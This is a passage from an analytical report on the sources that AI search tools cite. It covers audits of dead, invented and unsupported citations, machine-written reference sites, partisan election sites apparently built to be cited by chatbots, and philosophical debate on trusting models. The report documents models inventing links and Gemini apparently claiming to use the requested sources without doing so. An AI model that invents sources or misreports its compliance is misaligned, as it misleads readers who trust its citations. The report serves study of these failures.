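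These scores measure variety, not truth, so a set of web pages with more false claims would count as more varied. The comparison is about what a whole population would come across if many people asked about the same thing, since no one person reads 40 pages or asks a question in 200 ways. For that purpose the trend is favourable, as newer models were more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen.

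Two later studies still find that AI narrows the range of answers. Aral and colleagues report that Google's AI answers were less varied than its ordinary results in every category of question, even after they reworded both in the same style. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, looked only at valid answers, so false ones did not add to the measured variety. They found that leading models often return to a small set of standard answers when many others would be equally correct.

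### What a link does to the reader

The system attaches citations last. Audits have found that pages often don't support the text that cites them, so it matters whether readers notice.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 American adults. Participants saw search results on nine subjects, including gun control, vaccines and inflation, and rated how accurate, complete and trustworthy the results were. Some saw text from Google's AI Overviews labeled as AI-generated, and others saw the same text presented as ordinary search results. The AI label lowered trust slightly, but this result did not hold up in one of the team's statistical checks.

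Adding links to the AI answers raised trust as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. The effect was larger among people without a college degree. Links clearly raised trust on only three of the nine subjects: inflation, jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of the police. They made no clear difference on gun control or immigration, perhaps because people held firmer opinions about those subjects.

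In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) got a similar result by giving people a chatbot's answers with no citations, one citation or five. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had picked them at random. Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less. Checking may have exposed bad citations, but people who already had doubts may also have been more likely to check.

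Links prompt some checking. Li and Aral's participants clicked more and spent longer on an AI answer with references than on one without. But people in an experiment know that researchers are studying their judgement, and in the browsing data that Chapekis and colleagues collected, only about one visit in a hundred led to a cited source. Most readers of an AI Overview therefore get the reassurance of a link without opening it.

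When Li and Aral coloured parts of an answer to show how sure the model was of them, trust fell, even when the colours marked some parts as highly certain. Aral and colleagues still recommend such markings, citing evidence that they reduce over-reliance without slowing people down. They also recommend linking each claim directly to the passage that supports it. Checking would then take seconds instead of minutes, but adding links can also raise trust among people who never open them.

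## How often do the cited sources support the answer?

Readers who trust a link without opening it assume that the cited page supports the answer. Auditors have checked thousands of cited pages and reported failure rates from 3% to 83%, in large part because they checked different things.

### Four tests and an invented answer

A citation has to pass four tests. The cited page must exist, be about the same subject as the sentence, state or imply what the sentence states, and be a reliable source for that kind of claim. A page that doesn't exist also fails the second and third tests, and a page about a different subject normally fails the third. Reliability has to be checked separately because it doesn't depend on how well the page matches the sentence.

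Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the University of Pennsylvania in five sentences, each with a link. (The answer and the links are invented.)

| Sentence in the answer | Where the link leads | Exists | On topic | Supports | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn dates its founding to 1740. | The university's history page, which gives 1740 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teaching began in 1751. | An address on Penn's website that never existed | No | – | – | – |
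| The college received its charter in 1755. | Tuition fees at Penn State, a different university | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The trustees changed the official date in 1899. | A good history of Penn that ends in 1849 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The change made Penn older than Princeton. | An unsigned, machine-written list of old universities that includes this claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Four of the five links work, three lead to a page on the subject, two lead to a page that supports the sentence that cites it, and one passes every test. An auditor could score this answer at 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, depending on the criterion. All five sentences are true, so none of these scores measures the answer's accuracy.

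The fourth test also depends on how the claim is worded. Penn's history page is the best source for what Penn claims about itself. If the first sentence were "Penn was founded in 1740", the same page would be a weaker source, because Penn is an interested party.

### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links that ten models gave in answers to 100 research questions. When a link failed, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it had none, meaning that the model had probably made up the address.

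Depending on the model, 5% to 18% of links were dead and 3% to 13% appeared to be invented. The archive is incomplete, so a real page that disappeared before anyone saved it would count as invented.

Four OpenAI models produced no stale links, so all their dead links appeared to be invented. OpenAI's deep research tool, which runs many searches and then writes a long report, had more dead links than any of the four, but about two thirds of them had once worked. That is what one would expect from a system that searched the web and got some outdated results.

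OpenAI's deep research tool invented 3.5% of its links, a smaller share than the company's ordinary search models (5.4% to 8.8%). But Google's deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro invented 13.3%, compared with 4.8% for the same model with ordinary search.

In a second test, Rao and colleagues checked 168,021 links from three newer models across 32 fields and found that 8.2% were dead. The rate was lowest in business (5.4%) and highest in theology (11.4%). For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate was 4.0% in mathematics but 17.4% in healthcare and medicine, where readers may most need to check the sources.

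Dead links are the easiest of these failures to fix because a program can find them without understanding the page. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short link-checking program and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. Dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors, but most of those sampled were real. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, used the program but kept proposing links that the program had already flagged.

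### The right subject without the fact

A working link to a relevant page is weak evidence that the page contains the cited fact. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, scored the same citations on the first three tests. The researchers, who work at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations on 130 research questions. Another language model then compared each sentence with the page it cited. These are the results for six of the models.

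| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The scoring was strict. A citation failed if the page contradicted the sentence, omitted the fact or left the matter uncertain, and the last column combines these cases. A link at the end of a passage also counted as citing every unlinked sentence before it. If a model wrote three sentences about Penn and put one link after the third, the page had to support all three. Many human writers would fail under that rule, because they often mean a citation to cover only the last sentence.

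Onweller and colleagues then varied how much two of the models could search by limiting their tool calls. The figures below are the share of citations that supported the sentences they were attached to.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every depth, more than 92% of the links still worked and more than 92% of the pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model combining many pages starts to mix up which fact came from which page. That is plausible, but their scoring rule may explain part of the fall. If a model that has read more writes longer passages between links, each link has to support more sentences.

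An earlier audit seems to point the other way. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine search and deep research products in August 2025. They split each answer into statements and drew up two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the first grid, C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the second, S, it is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the answer cites it there. Two scores follow:

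citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

In the invented answer about Penn, two of the five citations support their sentences, so its accuracy is 40%. Suppose the university's history page also gives the dates 1751 and 1755, and there are no other matches. That makes four cases in which a listed page supports a sentence. The answer cites two of them, so its thoroughness is 50%. A low thoroughness score means that listed pages supported the answer's sentences but often weren't cited for them.

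Narayanan Venkit and colleagues give a range of 40% to 80% for citation accuracy, although they also report 31.4% for GPT-5 in ordinary search mode. In deep research mode, GPT-5 scored 79.1%. The mode that searched more cited more accurately, but the two modes are different products and may differ in many other ways. About half of the sources listed in ordinary mode were never cited in the answer, so the length of the list was misleading.

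Some of the other figures are harder to interpret. For Perplexity's deep research mode, 58.0% of citations were accurate, yet 97.5% of the statements relevant to the question had no support in any listed source. Both figures can be correct only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements classed as irrelevant. The judge was again a language model, GPT-5, and its verdicts on support correlated with those of human annotators at only 0.62. The team came from Salesforce and Microsoft. Microsoft's Copilot, one of the products tested, scored 62.1%, in the middle of the deep research group.

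### Pages and encyclopaedias that a model wrote

A citation can pass the first three tests because a model wrote a fluent page on the right subject. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They extracted the text of 19,154 of the 26,266 pages the chatbots cited, and the detection program Pangram classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

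Detectors make mistakes, so Allaham and Diakopoulos first tested Pangram on texts of known origin. It correctly classified 200 human texts from before 2022 and 200 AI texts that they had generated. On 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written material, it missed 31%. If it missed the same share of AI-written pages among those cited and flagged no human-written ones, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-written, rather than the 16% it flagged (0.16 / 0.69). A perfect score on 200 human texts is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%, but that would account for fewer than a tenth of the pages it flagged. It is less clear how Pangram classifies human drafts polished with a chatbot.

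A machine-written page isn't necessarily a bad one. Pangram flagged pages in the American government's archive of medical papers and on a United Nations climate site. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026), a trade news report, carries a notice that an AI assistant drafted it and that a named editor checked the facts and approved it. A detector could well flag that page, but a person answers for it, which isn't true of many human-written pages. Such disclosure seems rare. Allaham and Diakopoulos checked 200 of the flagged pages for a statement about AI use and found none.

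Model-written reference sites are a more awkward case because they look like places where a careful reader would check facts. The chatbots cited 28 flagged pages from factually.co, the eighth-highest count of any site. The website calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and warns on its homepage that accuracy is hard. Similarly, xAI uses its Grok model to produce Grokipedia, a general encyclopaedia.

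Suppose a chatbot cites an article in such an encyclopaedia for Penn's founding date. The article exists, is about Penn, and gives 1740, but the chatbot and the model that wrote the article may have learned the date from the same web pages. If the article has references, the reader has to repeat the four tests on those. Wikipedia, the site the chatbots cited most often, needs the same checking, though its page histories show who changed what. The Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne has complained that chatbots rely too much on Wikipedia and that its Ukrainian edition often contains errors.

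### Election guides with something to sell

Some publishers now write for chatbots. One man used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a website meant to influence chatbots' answers about the American midterm elections of November 2026. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes tests that *The Washington Post* ran before the elections. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from non-profit groups, but by the second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too.

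Other sites copy the look of a local newspaper. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT cited a network of such sites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that 19 answers, about half of those tested in that NPR investigation, cited the network. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate. NPR could not find out who ran the network.

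According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard's September 2026 audit tested seven chatbots with prompts involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this type. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one answer described a cited site as partisan. ChatGPT had the highest rate, at 70.8%, and Grok the lowest, at 29.2%. If the answers were divided equally, each chatbot gave 24, and those rates would correspond to 17 answers and 7. Left-leaning sites appeared about three times as often as right-leaning ones, but they had also published much more during the period.

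Each sentence in the articles on these sites may be accurate. But the articles fail the fourth test because readers don't learn who paid for them, so readers can't check for interests and bias, as Goldman recommended for judging experts.

NewsGuard chose its prompts with the twelve sites in mind, so the 48.2% figure does not estimate how often chatbots cite partisan sites in general. The company also has a commercial interest in the problem. It has collected data on more than 35,000 news and information sources, and it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

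### What journalists found in news answers

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in March 2025 and reported in *We compared eight AI search engines* that they invented links and cited copied or syndicated versions of articles instead of the originals. A publisher's licensing deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations of its work.

A much larger test followed in late May and early June of the same year. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. They put more than 3,000 questions in 14 languages to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to a common set of 30 questions. The broadcasters' journalists found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of these answers and a significant sourcing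 problem in 31%.

Gemini accounts for much of the second figure. It had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it often attributed claims to a broadcaster without linking to that broadcaster. For example, when asked how the Los Angeles fires started, it gave the main factors "according to CBC News", but none of the five sources it listed were from CBC.

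The wording of the questions may have encouraged this. Each began by asking the chatbot to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users do. The report suggests that Gemini claimed to comply without doing so. The Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for links that make an answer look well researched but do not support it. Norway's NRK pointed out that when a chatbot invents an address on NRK's site for a disputed subject, a reader who gets an error message may conclude that NRK has quietly deleted the story.

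These results are well over a year old, and the products have changed since. Among answers that the BBC alone assessed, the share with a significant problem had already fallen from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, although the second round also switched some products from paid to free versions. The broadcasters have a stake in the findings because chatbots compete with them for audiences and use their work. Their report prints many of the faulty answers next to what the sources said, which partly addresses this concern.

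Results were more mixed by late 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff assessed the answers to 22 of the questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions on subjects such as asylum support. But some answers gave outdated facts or presented rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere, and attribution to sources was uneven. Full Fact assessed citations as one part of "transparency", along with qualities such as admitting uncertainty, so its findings are not directly comparable with a rate of citation support.

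### Why the rates differ so much

The results depend heavily on which questions are asked. Leaving sourcing aside, the broadcasters found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. Full Fact's results also varied with the questions. In August 2026, it published an analysis in which chatbots gave false answers about viral images and wars. The answers in its benchmark, from a month or two later, were generally accurate.

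Auditors also count different units. Onweller and colleagues scored each pairing of a sentence with a citation, while the broadcasters scored whole answers. Suppose 5% of citations have a serious fault and the faults are independent. An answer with nine citations, the average in Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, then has a 37% chance of containing at least one faulty citation (1 − 0.95⁹). A reader who saw "5%" in one report and "37%" in another could wrongly conclude that the second chatbot was much worse.

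Small decisions about what counts as an error can matter just as much. In Rao and colleagues' second test, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links went to Reddit, which limits automated visits. The team opened some of these links by hand, found that they worked, and counted all the Reddit links as live, which gave GPT-5.1 a dead-link rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as dead would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

Newer models do not always do better on support. In the tests by Onweller and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2. The same model can also behave differently in different products. Onweller and colleagues ran every model through a research system of their own, while Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected answers from the public websites, as a user would see them. Neither set of scores can be assumed to apply to a chatbot released since.

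Finally, the judge makes mistakes. If s is the true share of citations that support their sentences, a is the share of good citations that the judge wrongly rejects, and b is the share of bad ones that it wrongly accepts, the audit will report

measured support = s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b

Suppose 80% of citations support their claims, and the judge wrongly rejects 20% of those and wrongly accepts 10% of the rest. The audit would then report 66%. Anyone who knew the judge's two error rates could calculate the true 80% from that figure. A single correlation between the judge and human annotators, such as the 0.62 in *DeepTRACE*, isn't enough for this calculation because it doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

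## Can a reader gain knowledge by trusting a model whose training data are unknown?

A reader who never opens the links relies on the model itself, and can't find out what text most commercial models were trained on. The reader may still form a true belief, but knowledge requires more. Someone who correctly guesses that the University of Pennsylvania received its charter in 1755, for example, doesn't know that it did. Philosophers disagree about what else knowledge requires, and about whether a model is more like a person who tells us something or an instrument we read.

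### Testimony or thermometer

In philosophy, testimony is any case of one person telling another something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* describes a basic dispute over whether listeners need evidence that a speaker is reliable or only need the speaker to be reliable in fact.

Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) compare several answers in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*. Reductionists require evidence beyond the testimony itself, such as having found the speaker right before, and no sign that the claim is false. On the assurance view, the speaker's word is enough, because anyone who tells us something vouches for its truth. Paul Faulkner's trust theory adds that speakers have a reason to be honest because others depend on them and will punish a breach of trust.

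A model could meet the reductionist's requirement if its user had evidence of its reliability. The other two requirements are harder to meet. Álvarez and Espinosa point out that a loss of credibility may hurt the company but means nothing to the model. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that making a claim is an action for which someone must be answerable. They conclude that a machine's output cannot be testimony because nobody can hold a machine to account.

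A thermometer can give its user knowledge even though it has no sincerity or sense of responsibility. The user needs a reason to think it accurate, for example that it shows 0°C in melting ice. On the more permissive view, the thermometer only has to be accurate, even if the user has no such reason.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist teacher suggests that a speaker's beliefs matter less than the assurance and trust views imply. The teacher, Stella, rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it well because her job requires it. If her pupils still learn that humans evolved, then a speaker can pass on knowledge without having it, and a model's lack of beliefs does not by itself disqualify it as a source of knowledge.

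However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* observes that the biologists who wrote Stella's books presumably know what she doesn't. Some philosophers therefore require only that the first speaker in the chain have knowledge, though Lackey and others reject even that requirement. If the requirement is right, training data matter a great deal, because a model that repeats a biology textbook is in Stella's position, while one that repeats a government script may be passing on something that nobody ever knew.

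### Something in between

When a car's navigation system announces that a road is closed, the driver forms a belief from spoken words rather than an instrument reading. Freiman's *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024) lists three reasons why philosophers usually deny that this is testimony: the machine has no intentions, nobody can judge it as a responsible agent, and people can rely on it but not trust it in the full sense.

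Freiman and Miller had earlier proposed the term "quasi-testimony" for such cases. Álvarez and Espinosa quote their definition, which covers output that designers have made to feel enough like testimony to the people receiving it, and that conforms to a norm similar to those for human speakers. For example, passengers expect an airport announcement to be right much as they would expect airline staff to be right, and not only because earlier announcements were right.

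Freiman later proposed the concept of "AI-testimony" for chatbots. A person gains knowledge this way if an AI generates a statement with no other human directly involved, the person experiences it much like being told by someone, and the statement is true. Read literally, this definition counts lucky guesses as knowledge. If one of DeepSeek-V3's three attempts at Adam Kalai's birthday had been correct, a user would have met every condition by believing it, although the model was guessing. The definition needs a further condition that connects the answer to the facts.

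Álvarez and Espinosa consider the resemblance to testimony superficial, because an airport recording usually traces back to people who are responsible for it and a chatbot's sentence does not. Weng Hong (2026) raises the opposite objection in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, accepting AI testimony and arguing that "quasi-testimony" is an unnecessary category. In a 2023 talk to Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group*, the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker called AI testimony fake. Yet Freiman quotes her as accepting that a traveller who discovers that station announcements are automated still has good grounds to believe them. Fake testimony can evidently inform people, so calling AI testimony fake does not settle whether readers gain knowledge from it.

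Petruzella (2025) notes in *The Inconsistency Critique* that users argue with chatbots and accept their corrections, which nobody does with a thermometer. This shows only what users believe a chatbot is, and they may be mistaken.

In an abstract in a UC Irvine (2026) conference booklet, Ted Mark treats a model's answer as a report of what some speaker would say. One of his conditions for justified belief is that this speaker be an authority on the subject. If the training data are unknown, the reader may not be able to tell who the speaker is. For example, "Penn was founded in 1740" could be what a historian would say or what the university's publicity office would say.

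### Usually right but easily wrong

The most direct argument against trusting models comes from Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*. He first rules out the kind of trust people place in each other, because an informant has to present what they believe to be true and, in his view, models have no beliefs. That leaves the kind of trust a skydiver has in a parachute. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

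1. Trusting a source of information involves relying on it to be right.
2. Such reliance is appropriate only if the source could not easily be wrong. Pritchard calls this safety.
3. Knowledge also requires safety: a belief is not knowledge if the person could easily have formed a false one in the same way.
4. Generative AI can easily be wrong, even if it is usually right.
5. So a person whose only reason for a belief is that a model produced it does not have knowledge.

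The second step depends on a difference between safety and reliability. Pritchard imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump. He argues that it is reliable but that nobody should trust it. The example doesn't clearly illustrate the difference, because a 1% chance of death is reason enough to refuse the parachute, whether or not it nearly fails the other 99 times.

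His lottery example separates the two better. A ticket holder who concludes from the odds alone that the ticket has lost is almost certain to be right, but doesn't know it, since the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently. Reading the result in a respected newspaper does give the ticket holder knowledge, because the newspaper takes care to print the right numbers. This supports the third step. The example also shows that it can be sensible to act on a belief that falls short of knowledge, as when the ticket holder decides against a large purchase before seeing the result.

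Pritchard supports the fourth step with two kinds of error. Models invent facts and sources, and image systems can describe one picture correctly but fail on another that people see as identical. He also notes that a model usually withdraws a false claim as soon as a user objects. He takes this as a sign of indifference to truth rather than confusion or deceit.

### Newspapers, birthdays and capital cities

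Some of Pritchard's evidence is old. The work he cites on altered images dates from 2019, and his sources on invented facts date from 2025 or earlier. However, the tests of short factual questions described earlier showed that newer models still invent facts. How often they do so depends on the model, the question and how the system is set up.

Newspapers also make mistakes, so the argument might seem to rule them out too. Pritchard would presumably reply that a newspaper checks its lottery results. But it doesn't check everything equally well, and an early report of an explosion may give the wrong number of deaths. The method can easily lead to a false belief if it is described as "believing what newspapers print", but not if it is described as "reading lottery results in a respected newspaper".

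How broadly we describe the method also affects whether trusting a model counts as safe. Believing whatever a chatbot answers is unsafe. Asking a leading model for the capital of France is probably safe, since models rarely get capital cities wrong, but asking it for an obscure person's birthday is not. Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source, which makes his conclusion broader than his evidence supports.

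We have to limit how narrowly we describe the method. If we described it as "asking this question on the occasion when the model got it right", every true answer would count as safe. It is more useful to allow only distinctions that readers can make before they know the answer. Most people can tell a question about a capital city from one about an obscure birthday. They may be less able to tell that Penn's founding date is a matter of interpretation, so the model's answer about it can look as safe as its answer about France.

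Pritchard argues that a reader cannot gain knowledge by trusting a model alone, though he leaves open whether future systems will be safe. He allows that independent checking can supply what is missing. But a second model that learned from the same web pages may not provide an independent check, because it may share the first model's errors.

His evidence concerns invented facts, not the origin of the training data. A model could invent a birthday even if its whole training corpus were published. But the idea of safety can also apply to a model that invents nothing and consistently repeats official stories, even false ones. Suppose a government reports a good harvest, the report happens to be true, and a model repeats it. If the government would have reported the same after a bad harvest, a reader who believed the model could easily have been wrong.

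### The argument from provenance

The harvest example leads to a separate argument that doesn't need the concept of safety. When a model answers from memory, its answer depends on what it learned in training. If nothing suggests that the training data reflect the truth about a subject, the argument goes, the answer gives no reason to believe anything about that subject.

Reynolds (2026) argues in *Grounding Without Corrective Control* that human writing on many subjects has been corrected over time, as people reconsidered claims, checked records and withdrew mistaken reports. A model can inherit the results of these corrections if they survive training. But Reynolds warns that heavy propaganda, though shaped by party discipline and persuasion, can leave traces in a model as lasting as those of a scientific literature. A model's answer benefits from past corrections only if they brought the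 text closer to the facts rather than to a party line.

Reynolds gives the example "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." If the sentence comes from a calibrated test with logs and reference standards, there are several ways to detect an error. If a model generates the same sentence because such figures are typical of laboratory reports, it may still be true, but the way it was produced gives little support for it.

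How much support an answer gives depends on how likely the model would be to give it if it were false. For a reader who starts out thinking that a good and a bad harvest are equally likely,

P(good | answer) = P(answer | good) / (P(answer | good) + P(answer | bad))

Suppose a reader is 50% confident that a harvest was good and asks a model, which answers "good" 95% of the time after a good harvest. (All the figures here are invented.) If the model learned from newspapers that announce a good harvest every year, it also answers "good" 95% of the time after a bad one. A reader who gets that answer is still only 50% confident and has learned nothing. If the model learned from newspapers that usually report failures, it might answer "good" after only 20% of bad harvests, and the reader could then be 83% confident that the harvest was good.

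A reader who doesn't know which newspapers the model learned from is between these two cases. If both possibilities seem equally likely, the model's chance of answering "good" after a bad harvest averages 57.5%, and the reader's confidence should be about 62%. Not knowing the data therefore weakens the support for the answer but doesn't remove it, so the strict conclusion that text of unknown origin gives no reason to believe is too strong in this case. The support disappears only when the reader has reason to think the model would give the same answer whether the harvest was good or bad, or has no basis for estimating the chances.

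When a model's training data are unknown, the reader also cannot question the people whose claims it draws on. The online essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025) describes a man who judges a woman untrustworthy because two people told him so, though both had heard it from the same third person. He could discover this by asking each of them how they know, but a model's answer may combine such accounts without identifying who gave them.

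### A track record instead of a pedigree

One reply to the argument is that readers don't need to know what a model was trained on if it has a good record of accuracy, just as they don't need to know how a pocket calculator was made. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that an AI system need not understand the truth to produce justified outputs, so long as it reliably tracks the truth.

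This reply works for many questions. Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 questions with known answers and it gets 950 right. If they chose the questions at random from a larger set, the model's accuracy on the whole set is probably between about 94% and 96%. A user with another question of the same kind has a good reason to believe the model's answer, whatever the training data contained.

But testers can only grade answers they can check. They cannot grade a model's answer about who fired first in a border clash if the only witnesses were the two armies and each blames the other. Suppose a tenth of users' questions are like this. A model that answers 95% of the rest correctly could be right on anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5% of all questions, depending on how it does on the contested tenth, and its test results would be the same.

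A model's good results on questions with agreed answers don't justify assuming that it does about as well on contested ones. Questions often have agreed answers because several independent records survive, and models learn from those same records. Where a government has hidden or destroyed the evidence, testers have no answer key and the model has poor training data. State scripts were concentrated in the Chinese documents about certain leaders and institutions, so a perfect score on football questions would be a poor guide to the accuracy of a model's answers about those leaders.

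Testers can close part of this gap by waiting for disputed questions to be settled, as may happen when an archive opens or an inquiry reports. They can then put those questions to models whose training ended before the answers were agreed. Such a test would show how well a model did on questions that were still disputed when its training ended. However, the disputes that get settled may not be typical, and a government can keep its own claims out of the test by keeping its archives closed.

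Human experts also have unknown success rates on contested questions, but a historian can name the archives she used, and a reader can find out who paid for her research. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, draw on the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that a good informant must be recognisable as one. They argue that a source can be reliable on average without giving its user any sign of whether it is reliable in a particular case.

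### Claims that carry their own support

Readers can trust some answers without knowing the model's training data or past accuracy. In 2026, AI models found proofs of major mathematical results, and proof checkers verified them. These programs accept a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier steps. A model trained only on forged documents could in principle produce such a proof, and the proof would be just as valid.

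Other claims carry less of their own support.

| Output | How a reader can check it | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem with a computer-checked proof | Run the proof checker | The checker, and that the formal statement means what the reader thinks it means |
| A program that sorts names | Run it on test lists | That the tests cover the difficult cases |
| A summary of a report the reader has | Read the report | The report |
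| The number of people killed in a distant battle | Nothing in the answer helps | Whoever counted the dead, and everyone who passed the figure on |

In the first three cases, the reader gains knowledge with the model's help but not by trusting it, which is consistent with Pritchard's argument. This knowledge may still be of a limited kind. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) distinguishes reliably transmitting truths from having a reflective understanding of why they are true. For example, someone who runs a proof checker can know that a theorem is true without being able to follow any of the proof.

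Success with such claims also doesn't make a model reliable about the battle. Developers can train a model against a proof checker or a set of program tests, which corrects its errors during training. Reynolds points out that this correction covers only what the checker can test. Such training may make a model excellent at algebra without making its claims about casualties any more accurate.

A search can bring in evidence about the battle, but Reynolds sets five conditions for such a system to correct its errors. Information about the subject must reach the system. The system must be able to detect a conflict with its answer, and the check it uses must not share the original mistake. The conflict must be specific enough to act on, and the system must then improve the answer. Many of the failures in earlier sections break one of these conditions. For example, two copies of the same article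 are not independent checks, and Gemini identified a document as fan fiction but used it anyway.

### When fluency replaces judgement

Most readers don't sort claims this way before believing them. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that generated answers discourage them from doing so by giving them a single finished answer instead of a list of documents. They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation and produces "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

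There is evidence that links raise trust even among people who don't open them. A fluent answer about a battle looks the same as one about a capital city, so style gives the reader no reason to treat the two differently.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that models follow patterns in language, do not track truth, and produce true and false sentences by the same process. The last part is correct, but it doesn't follow that a model's answers are unconnected to the facts. Reynolds discusses Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It developed an internal representation of the board, and its predictions changed when researchers altered that representation. Training on sequences can therefore capture facts that the sequences fully determine, as a list of moves determines the position of the pieces. This reasoning doesn't extend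 to the size of a harvest, which official reports don't determine.

Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, are more hopeful. They argue that AI systems could earn trust by demonstrating competence, making falsifiable claims, and behaving in ways they call epistemically virtuous. They also want technical systems that record where information comes from. Readers could then judge a model by its track record and learn something about the origins of its claims. These are proposals for future systems rather than findings about current ones, and Google would benefit if people trusted its products more.

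Karnatak and colleagues set conditions for each interaction. A system should tell users where its competence ends and what to do about it, and let them inspect the evidence for a claim and challenge it. It should also give weight to the knowledge of people who use it or are affected by its answers. A general warning that AI can make mistakes would not meet these conditions.

An answer about Penn could meet much of this standard by giving 1740 as the university's official founding date, adding that teaching began in 1751, and linking to an account of the trustees' vote. If a government has destroyed the records of a harvest, a system may have only that government's own reports to link to. It could most usefully add that the harvest figure has no other source.

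## When may AI-generated text be cited, and what should be checked first?

Anyone who believes a chatbot's answer risks being wrong. Repeating the answer in an essay, a medical article or a court filing extends that risk to readers, who usually haven't seen the conversation. Publishers, style guides and courts now have rules about citing chatbots, but these often don't distinguish between two reasons for doing so.

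ChatGPT is a weak source for the claim that Penn was founded in 1740. But if a student writes "ChatGPT gave 1740 and did not mention the trustees' vote," the conversation is the best source to cite, whether or not 1740 is right, because the student is reporting what the chatbot generated.

Nogueira and Rein, two librarians at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, point out that a citation normally gives both credit and evidence. A writer who uses a chatbot may need to tell readers that it wrote a sentence, even though its output is not evidence that the sentence is true.

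### What the rules allow

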